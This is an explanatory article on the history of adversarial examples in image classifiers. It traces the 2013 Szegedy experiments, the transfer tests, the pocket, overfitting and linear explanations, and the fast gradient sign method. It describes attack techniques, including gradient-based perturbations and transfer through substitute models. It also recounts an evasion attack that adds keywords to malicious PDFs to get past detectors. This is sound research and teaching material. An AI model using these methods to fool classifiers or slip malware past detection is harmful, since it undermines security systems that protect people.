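# Adversarial examples: from suspected overfitting quirk to established phenomenon

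## What an adversarial example is and what would make it an artifact

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. In the standard case, the input is a photograph, the model names the object in it, and the altered photograph looks to a person just like the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they reported the effect in image-recognition networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses it for inputs that are close to an original by some measure of distance but change the model's prediction. The attacker changes only the input, not the training data or the finished model.

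### Classifiers, training and loss

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed set. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each image is grey and measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and its label is one of the ten digits. Colour images need three numbers per pixel. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) worked with a network that takes in 221 × 221 × 3 = 146,523 numbers and classifies photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Each image can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for every number in its list. Images that differ slightly are points close together, and the classifier divides the space into regions, each with a label.

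Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the label with the highest one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A model can have hundreds of millions of them. Training sets the weights using a training set, a collection of images with known labels, and a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a given image. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (how much a small change in each weight would change the loss), shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

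Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Comparing accuracy on the two sets exposes overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in the training sample that do not hold for new data. If most of the sevens in a training set happened to have a speck in one corner, a flexible model could learn to rely on the speck and would then do better on the training images than on the test images. But a test set contains ordinary images, so high test accuracy does not show how the model behaves on inputs that are close to an ordinary image but that no camera or pen has ever produced.

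An attacker looks for errors at those points. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient shows how much the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then adds a small change to the image, called the perturbation, that moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. Random noise of the same size is the natural control because it does not use the gradient. If noise caused as many errors as the perturbation, a general sensitivity to bad images would be enough to explain them.

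Szegedy and colleagues spelled out the assumption that makes the effect surprising. A good model is expected to keep assigning a high probability to the correct label for any image close enough to a training image, because a tiny change to the pixels does not normally change what the picture shows.

### How small is small

Write $x$ for the original image, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $x + \delta$ for the altered image. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change allowed, so that $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, and the altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a whole list of changes into one number. Two norms dominate the literature:

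- The max norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

A max-norm budget limits how much each pixel may change. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that it does not limit how many pixels change.

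A max-norm budget of 8/255 allows each value in an image to move up or down by as many as 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, since image files commonly store values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A grey value of 128 could become anything from 120 to 136. Changes of this size are close to the limit of what people can see. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Graese, Rozsa and Boult, 2016) puts the difference that people can make out in a direct comparison at 5 to 10 steps. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) allows up to 16, on the ground that viewers take changes of that size for slight noise if they notice them at all. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a budget of 4/255 to illustrate an imperceptible change.

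The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite order. If all 784 values of an MNIST image move by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is 28 × 0.031, or about 0.88, and the max norm is 8/255. Changing a single pixel from black to mid-grey gives 0.5 in both norms, which is smaller than the first change in L2 but about 16 times larger in the max norm. The L2 norm also depends on image size. Moving all 146,523 values of the larger format by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the image format.

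How large a change can be allowed also depends on what the images show. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin by noting that an image format with 256 levels discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to a smaller change. For MNIST, however, they allowed changes of up to 0.25, about eight times the budget in the example above. Nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank. People can see that the images have been altered, but they can still easily read the same digits.

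Neither norm measures human perception. *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) gives the example of rotating or shifting a picture, which can produce an enormous norm even though a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers still use these norms because they are easy to compute and make experiments comparable.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging perturbation within a given $\epsilon$, so it naturally produces an error rate. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so it naturally produces a distance for each image. Either kind can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

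### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST also recognizes gray-box attacks, in which the attacker knows, for example, the network's design but not its weights. An attacker who can't inspect a model can still train a substitute, make an adversarial example for it, and submit that example to the real target. If the target also makes an error, the example has transferred.

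NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case. But a white-box success on one model is rather weak evidence about neural networks in general, because a search with access to every weight of one network may well find a flaw that exists only in that network.

### Four ways the effect could have been an artifact

An artifact here is an effect that depends on some accidental detail of the set-up and disappears when that detail changes, so the way to test for one is to change the details. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recommends what sociologists call triangulation, which means studying the same question with several quite different methods and treating a recurring answer as more likely to be true than to be a product of any one method. For adversarial examples, the four obvious details to change are the training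 sample, the network, the exact input and the medium. A sceptic could have attributed the effect to any of them.

**Overfitting to one training sample.** A network with millions of weights can fit its training images closely and still behave arbitrarily on inputs between them. On this explanation, an attacker finds inputs where the network's behavior reflects chance features of its training sample. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that earlier work tended to attribute adversarial examples to the high dimension of the input or to statistical fluctuations in the training data. If overfitting is the cause, a second network trained on other data would have adversarial examples of its own, but those made for the first network should not fool it. To test this, one would train two networks on samples that share no images and try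 the examples made for one on the other.

An adversarial example could be a quirk of one trained network. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. Szegedy and colleagues called it natural to expect that the exact perturbation would be a random product of this variability. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a related hypothesis, that individual models have strange quirks that would disappear in an average over many models. If an adversarial example is such a quirk, it should stop working on another network, even one trained on the same data. One can test this by retraining from a new random start or with a different network design.

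If an adversarial example transfers between two networks trained on the same images, that counts against the quirk reading but not the overfitting reading, since both networks may have fitted the same accidental patterns in those images. Transfer between networks trained on disjoint samples counts against both readings.

**Isolated pockets** are tiny regions of input space where the model errs, surrounded by correct answers. Szegedy and colleagues suggested this explanation and compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. Every point on the number line has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet a point picked at random is almost never a fraction. Similarly, errors could lie next to practically every image and still almost never turn up in a test set, which would explain how a model can have adversarial examples and high test accuracy. Tabacof and Valle describe the sceptical version,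 in which adversarial images are isolated points that only a guided search with complete access to the model can reach. They add that thin pockets would be much less worrying than large regions.

If the errors lie in pockets, a small further change to the image should restore the correct label. To test this, Tabacof and Valle add random noise to an adversarial image, submit a hundred noisy copies to the classifier, and count how many keep the wrong label. They vary the strength of the noise from 1/32 to 32 times the variance of the original perturbation. An image in a pocket should regain its correct label under noise much weaker than that perturbation. They run the same test on the unaltered image for comparison.

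Adversarial examples might work only as digital files. Most attacks set pixel values exactly, but a camera or scanner changes those values by blurring and shifting the picture and adding noise. If the effect depends on what Kurakin and colleagues call "fine co-adaptation of exact pixel values", it should disappear once someone prints the image and photographs the print. Graese and colleagues argued in 2016 that merely capturing an image undoes most of the attack, and concluded that for text recognition adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

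Kurakin and colleagues defined a measure called the destruction rate. Among images that the model labels correctly in their original form but incorrectly in their adversarial form, it is the share whose adversarial form the model labels correctly after printing and photographing. A rate near 1 would support the view that adversarial examples work only as digital files, and a rate near 0 would be strong evidence against it. Unaltered images also have to be printed and photographed for comparison, because a poor photograph can cause errors on its own. Photographing also disturbs an image more than weak noise does, so an adversarial example might stop working when photographed even if it lies in a broad region of errors.

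| Reading | Prediction | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to one training sample | The altered images cause no special trouble for a model trained on other data | Train two networks on disjoint samples and try the adversarial examples of one on the other |
| Quirk of one trained network | The altered images cause no special trouble for another network, even with the same training data | Retrain from a new random start or with a different design and try the same images |
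| Isolated pockets | A small further change restores the correct label | Add random noise to the altered image and count how often the wrong label stays |
| Digital files only | A photograph of the altered image gets the correct label | Print and photograph altered and unaltered images and compare the errors |

### Whether it is real and why it happens

These tests help show whether the effect is real, but they provide much less evidence about its cause. Even if the same altered images caused errors across training samples and networks, under added noise and through a camera, the cause could still be the shape of the functions that networks compute, the way people train them, something in the images, or a mixture. An explanation can also be wrong without making the effect any less real. Early speculation, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe it, blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks,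 perhaps combined with too little protection against overfitting. If someone had refuted all of that, networks would still have mislabeled the altered images.

The question of whether adversarial examples are an artifact is easiest to confuse with the question of what causes them when discussing overfitting, which can be part of the answer to either. The artifact claim is that the effect comes entirely from the accidents of one training sample. But overfitting could also be a partial cause, to a greater or lesser degree. It might make networks more vulnerable and so reduce the perturbation an attacker needs. An experiment with disjoint training samples can refute the artifact claim while providing little evidence against overfitting as a partial cause.

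Buckner warns against assuming that every pattern that isn't noise is a genuine property of the things in the picture. A lens flare, for example, carries reliable information about where the light source is, but it is produced by the lens and isn't part of the scene. A network could likewise respond to patterns that hold up on new data but that its own processing has helped to create. Adversarial examples may also have more than one cause. Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on new data but that a small perturbation can reverse. They allow that some adversarial examples may arise in other ways.

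## The 2013 experiments and the first explanations

Szegedy and colleagues posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013 and last revised it in February 2014. Half of the paper is about what single units inside a network respond to. The other half contains the attack, the first transfer tests and a tentative explanation that does not fit the test results very well.

### Searching for the smallest change

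The attacker picks an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The first condition requires the classifier to return the chosen label, and the second keeps every pixel in the valid range. This is a targeted, minimum-norm attack.

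The first condition makes the problem hard. A label stays the same until it suddenly flips, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with the loss for label $l$, which changes smoothly and falls as the model assigns $l$ a higher probability:

$$\text{minimize } c\,|\delta| + \text{loss}_f(x+\delta,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^m.$$

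The constant $c$ sets the penalty for a large change. For a given $c$, they solved the problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that uses gradients and a running estimate of how the gradients change. They then searched over values of $c$ for a small change that still produced the label $l$. This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no higher local minima where the search could get stuck. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the result is approximate, and a smaller perturbation may exist.

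They tried the attack on small networks for MNIST digits, on the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and on a network with about a billion weights that other researchers had trained without labels on 10 million YouTube images. It worked on every image they tried. They showed a random selection of the photographs altered for AlexNet, which labeled all of them "ostrich".

They measured the size of a change as its root-mean-square value per pixel,

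$$\text{distortion}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2},$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $n$ the number of pixel values. This is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so for MNIST one multiplies by 28 to get the L2 norm. The average distortion over 64 AlexNet images was 0.0065, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The MNIST attacks needed about ten times as much.

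### Linear classifiers can be attacked too

The MNIST experiments included three linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and choose the digit with the highest sum. They differ only in the strength $\lambda$ of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights that researchers commonly use against overfitting. The last column gives the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero.

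| Model | Training error | Test error | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\lambda=10^{-4}$ | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, $\lambda=10^{-2}$ | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, $\lambda=1$ | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, hidden layers of 100 and 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, hidden layers of 200 and 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

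The most heavily regularized linear classifier does slightly better on new digits than on its training digits, so it shows no sign of overfitting, yet the attack brought its accuracy to zero. A linear classifier also can't have isolated pockets, because its boundaries are flat and the region for each digit is a single connected piece. This row of the table therefore shows that the attack can succeed without overfitting or extreme nonlinearity, at least at that distortion.

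The weakness of this evidence is that anyone can see the distortion. A value of 0.14 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 3.9, or some 36 grey levels per pixel. The classifier also gets one digit in five wrong even without an attack. The required distortion more than doubles as $\lambda$ rises, as one would expect if overfitting made models easier to attack but wasn't the whole cause. However, the clean error nearly triples over the same range, so the three linear models alone cannot show how much of this increase comes from reduced overfitting.

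Between the linear models and the networks, better accuracy on ordinary digits did not bring more resistance to distortion. The network with two layers of 100 units makes less than a quarter as many test errors as the best linear classifier, but slightly less distortion is enough to fool it.

Random noise was far less damaging than adversarial perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues showed digits under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make them hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although their distortion was only about 0.06.

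### Two halves of MNIST

They first tested each model in the table on the images altered for the others, to find out whether the examples fooled more than one network. The results were uneven. Images altered for the network with layers of 200 caused a 20.3% error rate on the one with layers of 100, where larger Gaussian noise caused no errors. But images altered for the network with layers of 100 did not transfer to the most regularized linear classifier, which mislabeled 21.1% of them and 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

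All these models had seen the same training images, so overfitting could still have explained the transfer that occurred. Szegedy and colleagues then split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C share a design with two layers of 100 units, while B has layers of 123 and 456 units. All three mislabel about 2% of the test set. This time the attack started from test images, which none of the networks had seen in training.

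| Change to the test images | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
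| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

With the alterations at their original size, C misclassifies 5.9% of the images altered for A, against 2.4% of images with noise of similar size. C still labels about 94% of the altered images correctly, so from this row alone a reader could reasonably conclude that adversarial examples are mostly specific to one network and its training sample.

The figure is low partly because the attack looks for the smallest change that works, which leaves each image barely across A's boundary. A second network whose boundary lies slightly further out will still classify the image correctly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore enlarged each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1, about 1.6 times the original size, without changing its direction. The error on C rose to 43%. Noise of the same size gave an error of 2.7%, so the rise must also depend on the direction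 found on A.

If the effect came entirely from overfitting to one training sample, C should have misclassified the images with enlarged perturbations no more often than images with random noise. It misclassified them about sixteen times as often. This result, from the first paper on the subject, is strong evidence against the artifact claim for these networks.

This result still leaves considerable room for overfitting as a partial cause. With the alterations enlarged, images altered for A cause 98% errors on B, which has a different design but the same training images, and only 43% on C, which has the same design but other training images. Changing the data reduced transfer much more than changing the design did. With only three networks, the exact gap should be read cautiously. Images altered for C cause 27% errors on A and 50% on B, although A and B learned from the same half. Both halves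 also come from one collection of digits, prepared in one way, so any pattern peculiar to MNIST would be in both. The paper reports no such split for photographs, and later transfer studies extended the test to them.

### What the authors claimed

Szegedy and colleagues concluded from these results that the effect is to some degree universal and "not just the results of overfitting" to one network or one choice of training images. The word "just" rules out overfitting as the full explanation but leaves open whether it contributes.

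They nevertheless pictured the errors as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. In the closing discussion, they offered the comparison with the rational numbers only as a possible explanation and added that they had no deep understanding of how often such errors occur. They did not measure the size of any pocket in the paper.

The analogy is coherent, and Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned it into a classifier for numbers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The classifier sorts numbers into positive and negative but is designed to give the wrong answer for every rational number, so it would pass practically any test on randomly drawn numbers. But Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why a trained network should behave like such a strange rule, or what would create the pockets.

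Goodfellow and colleagues raised a further difficulty a year later. If errors sit at very precise locations in a complicated function, two networks trained separately should have them in different places, which is hard to reconcile with the 43% figure. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the errors fill broad regions and come from networks being too linear.

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability inside AlexNet. For each layer, they computed an upper bound on how much it can magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A tiny change in the pixels could in principle become enormous by the last layer, though the actual magnification may be far lower. Szegedy and colleagues note that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones don't prove that any exist.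 The bounds also don't explain why different networks make the same errors.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggested treating the errors as gaps that training could fill. The researchers kept a pool of fresh adversarial examples and mixed them into the training set of a 100-100 network. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a regularization method that switches off random units during training. The error improved only when they also made adversarial examples for the inner layers.

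### Who believed it was overfitting or nonlinearity?

In the usual history, researchers first blamed overfitting or extreme nonlinearity, then found they were wrong. The main source for this history is the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, whose abstract attributes both ideas to "early attempts at explaining this phenomenon" without naming anyone who held them. Szegedy and Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the 2013 one, so the remark may partly describe their own earlier thinking. Tanay and Griffin do read the 2013 paper as suggesting that high nonlinearity made the pockets possible. That paper calls a network's output a highly nonlinear function of the input, but it does not develop the point into an explanation.

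Goodfellow repeated the charge for a wider audience. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article for the data-science site KDnuggets, he listed misconceptions that he said had become widespread, including that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples, that they occur in small pockets, and that standard regularization would easily get rid of them. Again he didn't say who held these views. His slides for a Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016), show a sketch of adversarial examples from overfitting next to one of adversarial examples from excessive linearity, also without attribution. The article and slides are good evidence that Goodfellow kept encountering these ideas, but he was the leading advocate of the rival explanation, linearity.

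Gu and Rigazio (2014) are the clearest example of researchers who held the pocket view and then tested it, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They at first assumed that a network's blind spots were "small and localized", in which case a little extra noise should push an adversarial image back out. They added Gaussian noise to adversarial digits and averaged the network's answers over 20 runs. With moderate noise at the input and in every hidden layer, their convolutional network (a design that applies the same small filters across the whole image) recovered the correct label for only about 35% of the digits. They concluded that the blind spots are relatively large.

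Blurring worked better than adding noise. A mild blur cut one small network's error on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 43.5%, while raising its error on clean digits only from 1.8% to 2.6%. But noise is the fairer test of the pockets explanation, because it moves the image in a random direction, while a blur specifically removes fine detail. Gu and Rigazio took the blur's success to mean that most of the perturbation consists of such detail. Even with noise, a third of the images recovered.

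They then trained an autoencoder, a network that outputs a cleaned copy of its input, to remove the perturbations. It removed over 90% of the errors, including errors on networks whose adversarial examples it had never seen. But when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as one network, the attack needed even less distortion, an average of 0.049 instead of 0.084 for one of the small networks. So they added a training penalty that discourages each layer from magnifying small changes in its input. Fooling the same network now took a distortion of 0.107, but its test error rose from 1.8% to 2.3%, and the attack still succeeded on every image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls this perhaps one of the earliest defenses. Another survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), adds that many stronger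 attacks have appeared since.

Gu and Rigazio attributed the weakness to deficiencies in the training procedure and objective rather than to overfitting. The objective rewards correct labels on the training images but doesn't require the network to give the same answer for nearby images.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi reached a similar view in slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, which he later published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He wrote that the networks "aren't over-fitting in any obvious sense", since they do well on new images from the same source. He found the layer bounds unpersuasive because they describe a network's behavior over the whole input space, not near a given image. He speculated that even ten million training images leave big gaps around every image, and that nothing in training makes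 a network behave smoothly inside them. David Choi, an audience member, wondered whether the effect might be a general feature of very high dimensions, where most points of a region lie close to its surface. On the comparison to the rational numbers, Shalizi agreed that a dense set of errors need not show up in the average error rate, but wished "good luck" to anyone trying to prove that such a set exists.

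There is little evidence in the record that researchers dismissed adversarial examples as overfitting. Szegedy and colleagues proposed that the examples lie in pockets of the input space, but denied that overfitting was the whole explanation. Gu and Rigazio started from the idea that they occupy small blind spots, then gave it up. Neither paper argues that adversarial examples are merely an accident of one training sample. Tanay and Griffin came closest to an overfitting view in 2016, but they called only the strongest adversarial examples "symptomatic of overfitting". Outside research, the popular mistake may have been to see the results as a flaw specific to deep learning. Andrej Karpathy complained about this confusion among laymen in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, pointing out that simple linear classifiers have the same problem.

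### Earlier attacks in computer security

Security researchers had been doing something very similar for years. Earlier in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues had published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which also uses gradients to alter an input. Their classifier gives each file a score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attack alters the file step by step to lower its score, while keeping it within a set distance of the original.

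As an illustration, they attacked a linear support vector machine trained on 100 MNIST digits to tell a 3 from a 7. This kind of classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The altered 3 looked only weakly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labeled it a 7. The main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can't easily delete keywords without breaking the file, but can add them. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had to train a substitute classifier on only 100 files.

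Biggio and colleagues had a different purpose from Szegedy and colleagues. A modified malicious PDF had to keep working, but it did not have to look like the original. The neural networks in these experiments also looked harder to attack than the linear classifiers, apparently because their score was so flat in places that the gradient provided no useful direction. The attack succeeded more often when Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones.

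Their explanation of why evasion works partly resembles the overfitting one. They argued that little constrains the classifier's score where training examples are scarce, and that a small training set makes this worse. They too called such regions blind spots. But the attack on their linear classifier did not depend on blind spots. It raised the count of the keyword with the most favorable weight to its limit, then moved to the next keyword.

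Such attacks also predated 2013. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to histories that begin with deep networks and trace the field to work from 2004. In that work, Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters with a few changes that left the message readable. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), evasion research before Biggio and colleagues' attack covered only linear classifiers and others with similarly simple boundaries. Security researchers had therefore found the weakness in linear models before nonlinear ones, which should have made extreme nonlinearity seem an unlikely general cause from the start.

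## The linear explanation, its tests and its limits

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks have adversarial examples for the same reason that linear classifiers do. Their explanation requires only that the input has many pixels and that the score responds to each of them at a roughly constant rate, so it doesn't depend on overfitting or on low-probability pockets of input space.

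### Many small changes add up

With only two classes, a linear classifier needs a single weighted sum, the score $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and chooses the class by checking whether it is above a threshold. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$:

$$w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\delta.$$

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score as far as possible without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Each pixel contributes $w_i\delta_i$, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. The best choice is $+\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, or $\delta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. All the contributions then have the same sign, and they add up to

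$$w\cdot\delta=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight and $n$ the number of pixel values. To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses every sign.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of similar size, the typical shift is only $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, so an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can produce a shift $\sqrt{n}$ times larger. The table shows the calculation for an illustrative mean weight of 0.1.

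| Image | $n$ | $\epsilon$ | Aligned shift, $\epsilon mn$ | Typical random shift, $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.1 | 7.84 | 0.28 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 1/255 | about 59 | 0.15 |

Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, turns a digit's score of 4 into a probability of 98%. The aligned change can lower the score to −3.84 and the probability to 2%, while a typical random change of the same size per pixel leaves the probability at about 98%. In the photograph, the aligned change moves each value by the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, but still shifts the score more than seven times as much as it does for the digit.

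Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture. Here, the classifier responds to the faint signal that matches its weights, even when other signals in the image are far stronger.

The calculation explains why random noise does so little damage, as the 2013 experiments had found. It also predicts that training on noisy images will give little protection, because noise is nearly unrelated to any particular set of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of digits under their attack. A network trained with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ added to each pixel misclassified 86.2%, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between those limits misclassified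 90.4%.

The linear explanation is weakest on the role of $n$. The formula makes large images look far more vulnerable than small ones, but only if the weights don't shrink as images grow and the ordinary score $w\cdot x$ stays moderate. Tanay and Griffin objected that this score normally grows with $n$ too.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network's output is not a weighted sum of pixels. Near a given image, however, one can approximate its loss $J$ by a linear function:

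$$J(x+\delta)\approx J(x)+\delta\cdot g,\qquad g=\nabla_x J.$$

The gradient $g$ now takes the place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the most damaging perturbation under a max-norm budget:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation per image, far fewer than the 2013 search needed. If the approximation were exact, the loss would rise by $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

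The approximation might hold all the way out to $\epsilon$ because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, designers make networks behave linearly on purpose so that they are easier to train. The common ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Designers usually tune even sigmoid units, which have an S-shaped response, to stay on the straight middle part of the curve. If this design choice makes networks vulnerable, a crude attack derived from a linear model should also work on them.

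It did. The table shows each model's error rate under FGSM and the average probability it gave to its wrong answers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Model | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
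| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MP-DBM (also models the images themselves) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Without an attack, logistic regression gets 1.6% of these 3s and 7s wrong, and the MP-DBM gets 0.88% of all digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues included the MP-DBM to test the rival idea that a model which learns what real digits look like would not be fooled by altered ones.

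The success of a method that uses so little computation is good evidence that the gradient at the original image remains informative some distance away. It is weaker evidence that the network is close to linear over that distance, because an attack can succeed even if the loss rises nonlinearly. The maxout network also classified about one digit in ten correctly after the attack, while the linear softmax classifier got almost none right.

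The departure from linearity is easier to see on ImageNet. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, FGSM produces error rates of about 63–69% for every $\epsilon$ from 2 to 32 grey levels. A step of two levels is too small to see, so the attack works on ImageNet, but a step sixteen times larger barely raises the error rate. In a linear softmax classifier, the loss would keep rising along the attack direction and nearly every image would be misclassified, at least until pixels reached the limits of their range, so the real network must curve well before that.

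### Do the errors fill regions or pockets?

If an attacker keeps changing an image in the same direction after it crosses the decision boundary, the image should soon leave any isolated pocket of errors, but if the model's score is roughly linear, it should stay misclassified.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and recorded the maxout network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores formed long straight segments. The network gave the correct label only in a narrow range around the original image, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of $\epsilon$. Maxout networks are piecewise linear by construction, so straight segments were expected, and the informative result is their length. The published plot covers only this image and this direction.

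They argue from this that a perturbation's direction matters more than the exact point it reaches. A perturbation only has to point at least partly along the gradient and be large enough, and a great many perturbations besides $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$ do both.

A linear score also keeps growing far from the training data, which leads to a different kind of error. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to the classifiers, the maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, and the softmax classifier did so for 59.8%. These images show no digit, so they aren't adversarial examples, but one would expect such confident answers from models that extrapolate linearly.

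Tabacof and Valle tested the pocket explanation with a noise test that does not depend on one line. They ran it on 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: logistic regression and a convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, a convolutional network for ImageNet. For OverFeat, the 125 images came from 25 photographs, each altered towards five different wrong labels.

To restore all the correct labels, the noise added to the adversarial images had to be considerably stronger than the perturbation that had caused the errors, especially on ImageNet. The adversarial images therefore do not sit in tiny, isolated pockets, though the regions around them were much less stable than those around the original photographs and digits.

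Noise with the same variance as the perturbation has about the same length, but it spreads over all $n$ dimensions and moves the image along any one direction by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of that length. That fraction is 1/28 for MNIST and 1/383 for OverFeat. If the boundary were flat, noise of that strength would rarely bring an image back across it unless the image was almost exactly on it, and ImageNet images should tolerate more noise than MNIST images. Both predictions agree with the general pattern.

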